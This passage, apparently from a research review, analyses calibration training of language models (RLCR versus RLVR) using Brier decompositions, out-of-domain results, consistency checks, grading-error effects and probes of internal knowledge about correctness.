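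Ackermann and Emanuilov disagree with the hypothesis more directly. They hold that a model's probabilities reflect patterns in text rather than knowledge or ignorance. Experiments can test this claim, but a good calibration score alone can't settle it.

### How much of a good Brier score comes from knowing the average?

The Brier score combines several things, and we can separate them by grouping answers that have the same stated confidence. Suppose group k contains n(k) of the N answers, with confidence q(k) and accuracy acc(k), and the overall accuracy is m. Then:

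Brier = Σ (n(k)/N) × (q(k) − acc(k))² − Σ (n(k)/N) × (acc(k) − m)² + m(1 − m)

The first term is calibration error, with the gaps squared. The second is resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between the groups and is the only term that lowers the score. The third is uncertainty, which depends only on how often the model is right.

The formula follows from two steps. Within a group, the average squared error is the variance of the results, acc(k)(1 − acc(k)), plus the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Averaged over all groups, that variance equals m(1 − m) minus the resolution.

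A model that always states its average accuracy has no calibration error and no resolution. If it is right 62.1% of the time, as RLCR was on HotpotQA, its Brier score is 0.621 × 0.379, or about 0.235. RLCR scored 0.21 and RLVR scored 0.37. Replacing RLVR's constant 100% confidence with a constant 62% would have achieved about five sixths of RLCR's improvement, and the remaining sixth required telling right answers from wrong ones.

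The table makes the same comparison for other results from Damani and colleagues. The constant forecast for each test is the RLCR model's accuracy on that test.

| Model and test | RLCR accuracy | Brier, RLVR | Brier, constant forecast | Brier, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.235 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA with paragraphs removed | 44.4% | 0.54 | 0.247 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
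| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.3% | 0.38 | 0.237 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 61.8% | 0.36 | 0.236 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BigMath | 68.7% | 0.32 | 0.215 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with warm-up, BigMath | 70.5% | 0.32 | 0.208 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

For OLMo-2 and Qwen3, RLCR did no better than the constant forecast. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance, but their remaining calibration error cancelled the benefit. These two results fit the sceptical view that the models mostly learned their average success rate from the reward.

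Qwen2.5 clearly learned more than that. Its advantage over the constant forecast was largest on maths after the warm-up and on HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed. On those HotpotQA questions, the model could often detect that the evidence it needed was missing. This helps predict whether its answer is right, but detecting a missing paragraph is easier than detecting a false answer.

AUROC has a similar weakness as evidence. It compares answers to different questions, so a model could score well just by recognising which questions are hard. A stricter test compares different answers to the same question, and the voting experiment by Damani and colleagues does this indirectly. If confidence depended only on the question, every answer to that question would have the same weight, and a confidence-weighted vote would always agree with an ordinary one. The weighted vote was more accurate,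 so the RLCR model's confidence must have tended to favour correct answers over wrong ones to the same question.

### Does confidence still follow accuracy on unfamiliar questions?

For the HotpotQA-trained model, Damani and colleagues also report results on each of the six out-of-domain tests separately. The table compares these results with two constant forecasts. One is the model's actual accuracy on each test, which nobody would know in advance. The other is always 44.4%, the model's accuracy on new questions of the kind it trained on.

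| Test | RLCR accuracy | Brier, RLCR | Brier, constant at actual accuracy | Brier, constant 44.4% | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 45.4% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
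| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Average | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.68 |

RLCR beat the first constant forecast only on TriviaQA. That comparison is demanding because the constant already reflects how difficult the test is, and predicting the difficulty of an unfamiliar test is one of the hardest parts of the problem. RLCR did better than the second constant on average and clearly better on three of the six tests, but worse on SimpleQA and GPQA.

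The model adjusted its confidence to the difficulty of each test, but far too little. Average confidence cannot differ from average accuracy by more than the ECE, which was 0.34 on SimpleQA and 0.30 on CommonsenseQA. The model's average confidence was therefore at most 46% on SimpleQA and at least 61% on CommonsenseQA. If both averages were close to those limits, confidence rose by about 15 points from SimpleQA to CommonsenseQA, while accuracy rose by 79.

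One SimpleQA question asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The RLVR model named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model wrote that it would need to look this up, named a "Dr. David W. Schiedek", said he wasn't well known in the field, and gave 25% confidence. RLCR's response is much less misleading, but 25% is still high for a name the model had just given reasons to doubt.

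The model's ordering of answers by confidence transferred better than the confidence levels. AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.74 on four of the tests, slightly higher than on HotpotQA. On these four tests, a developer could use some graded examples to correct the levels while keeping the ordering. But even the ordering was poor on obscure facts and graduate-level science, where users may most need a warning.

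### Are the confidences consistent with each other?

If a model gives "Lyon" 70% confidence and "Paris" 60%, and at most one of them can be right, we can tell without knowing the correct answer that its confidences are too high by at least 30 points in total.

Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer and added up the averages. On HotpotQA, RLCR's totals clustered tightly around 1. A model that always stated 62% would fail this test despite its perfect ECE. Its total would be 0.62 if it always gave the same answer, 1.24 if it gave two different answers and 1.86 if it gave three.

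The model's stated confidence also varied noticeably more when it solved a question again from scratch than when it reanalysed the same answer. Its confidence therefore depended partly on the particular solution.

On unfamiliar questions, the totals went above 1 for both RLCR and RLVR, although RLCR's stayed much closer to 1. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their models may still give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

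Consistent confidences can also be wrong. A model that gives 50% to each of two false answers passes the test. Consistency is even weaker evidence when training enforces it. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to list several possible answers with a confidence for each. For questions with only one correct answer, it added a reward for keeping the total at or below 100%. On HotpotQA questions with missing evidence, the model's three answers included the correct one only 27% of the time. Confidences that added up to 100% on those questions would follow the rule but overstate the chance that the list included the correct answer by 73 points.

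### What if the checker is wrong?

A model that maximises the RLCR reward reports its chance of satisfying the checker, not its chance of being right. Suppose the checker rejects a share f of correct answers and accepts a share e of wrong ones. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence to state is:

q = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − e − f)p

With f at 10% and e at 5%, an answer with a 90% chance of being correct should get a stated confidence of 81.5%, and one with a 20% chance should get 22%. The errors narrow the range of stated confidence but keep the answers in the same order. Anyone who knew the two error rates could work out p from q.

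A checker that is equally likely to err on any answer is the mild case. Real checkers make more mistakes on some kinds of answer than on others. One HotpotQA question, given without the relevant paragraphs, asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas. The reference answer was "Lithuanian-born French". RLCR's model answered "French" with 40% confidence, and RLVR's answered "American". The checker required an exact match, so it would mark both wrong. Under the RLCR reward, the best confidence for "French" would have been 0, although many people would accept that answer. Over thousands of questions, this could teach a model which kinds of answer tend to match the reference string rather than which are true.

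Wrong reference answers are a more serious problem. If a reference answer contains a common misconception, the outcome reward trains the model to state that misconception confidently, much as next-word training would. A test with the same mistake in its reference answers would then show excellent calibration.

Grading the test differently from the training gives some protection. Damani and colleagues trained their model with exact matching but used a language model to grade its TriviaQA answers. ECE on TriviaQA was only 0.06, so the model's calibration wasn't limited to exact-match grading. TriviaQA's reference answers could still contain mistakes that are also common in pretraining text. A more direct experiment would be to corrupt a known share of the rewards during training, then compare the model's confidence with carefully verified answers.

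### Does outcome training remove knowledge of errors, or only its expression?

A model might contain information about whether its answers are right without showing it in what it writes. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) defines a model as knowing something to the degree that a linear probe can predict it from the model's internal activations, and as expressing it to the degree that we can predict it from the model's answer.

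A model's answers can carry no information about which items in a task are valid, even when its activations do. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "yes" on all 1,703 trials of a verification task, including 503 foils. Probes on its activations could still classify the items, including types of foil that the probes hadn't trained on.

Larger studies support the same conclusion. According to *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), Orgad and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can represent the correct answer internally while writing a wrong one. *Right Makes Might* (2026) cites a finding by Guo and colleagues that a linear probe can predict a response's reward nearly as well as a full reward model. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) examined whether models can recognise maths problems that have no solution. Probes could detect both whether a problem was solvable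 and whether the model would say so, but the two corresponded to different directions in the model's activations. This could explain how a model can detect a faulty question and answer it anyway.

Probes have limits as evidence. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may pick up information that the model never uses. It may also find a feature that merely correlates with the truth. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* notes this doubt about methods that search for knowledge without labels, which may instead find whatever feature is most prominent.

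To learn how outcome training affects this internal information, we need to measure it during training. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, measured it at 13 checkpoints from a single RLVR run of OLMo-2-1B. They took school maths problems that the model had solved, planted a mistake in an early step of its solution, for example by adding 3 to a number, and had the model continue from there. A probe then used the activations at a later number that depended on the faulty step to predict whether the solution contained a planted mistake.

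The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint, and the differences were within the margin of error. Results were similarly flat for two other kinds of planted mistake. Meanwhile, the model's accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. A probe on the final answer could tell early checkpoints from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93, which shows that the method could detect change. At the reasoning steps, its ability to tell them apart was close to chance.

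This suggests that RLVR left the model's information about arithmetic mistakes intact and mainly changed how it produced final answers. But the model was small, the accuracy gain was modest, and the first checkpoint came after 200 steps of training, so any information lost before then would not show up. A planted mistake may also be easier to detect than one the model makes itself.

Damani and colleagues provide a rougher comparison with a larger model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on HotpotQA and, separately, on maths, then measured how well different signals separated right answers from wrong ones on MATH-500. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.79 after HotpotQA training but only 0.54, little better than chance, after maths training. A linear probe scored 0.67 in both cases. The activations seem to have kept information about correctness that the output probabilities stopped reflecting.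 However, the probe for the maths-trained model had learned from maths solutions, while the other had learned from HotpotQA answers. This gave the maths probe an advantage that could hide some loss of information in the activations.

The written solutions also contain information that the stated confidence leaves out. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers to predict correctness from either RLVR's responses or RLCR's responses with the confidence number removed. A 7-billion-parameter classifier did about equally well with both, but smaller classifiers did better with RLCR's responses, which included an analysis of possible mistakes. The analysis therefore made uncertainty easier for the smaller classifiers to detect, but gave the larger one little information that wasn't already in the solution. Fan and colleagues' result is consistent with this, because averaging over the confidence numbers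 a correctness-trained model might have written greatly improved its ranking of answers without retraining.

The results are different for factual recall. On TriviaQA, RLCR's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.50 for the token probabilities of the HotpotQA-trained RLVR model and 0.47 for the probe. The calibration reward may have taught the model to recognise doubtful facts, or it may have brought out information that the other two methods missed. Training the same kind of probe on trivia answers from the base, RLVR and RLCR models would help distinguish these explanations.
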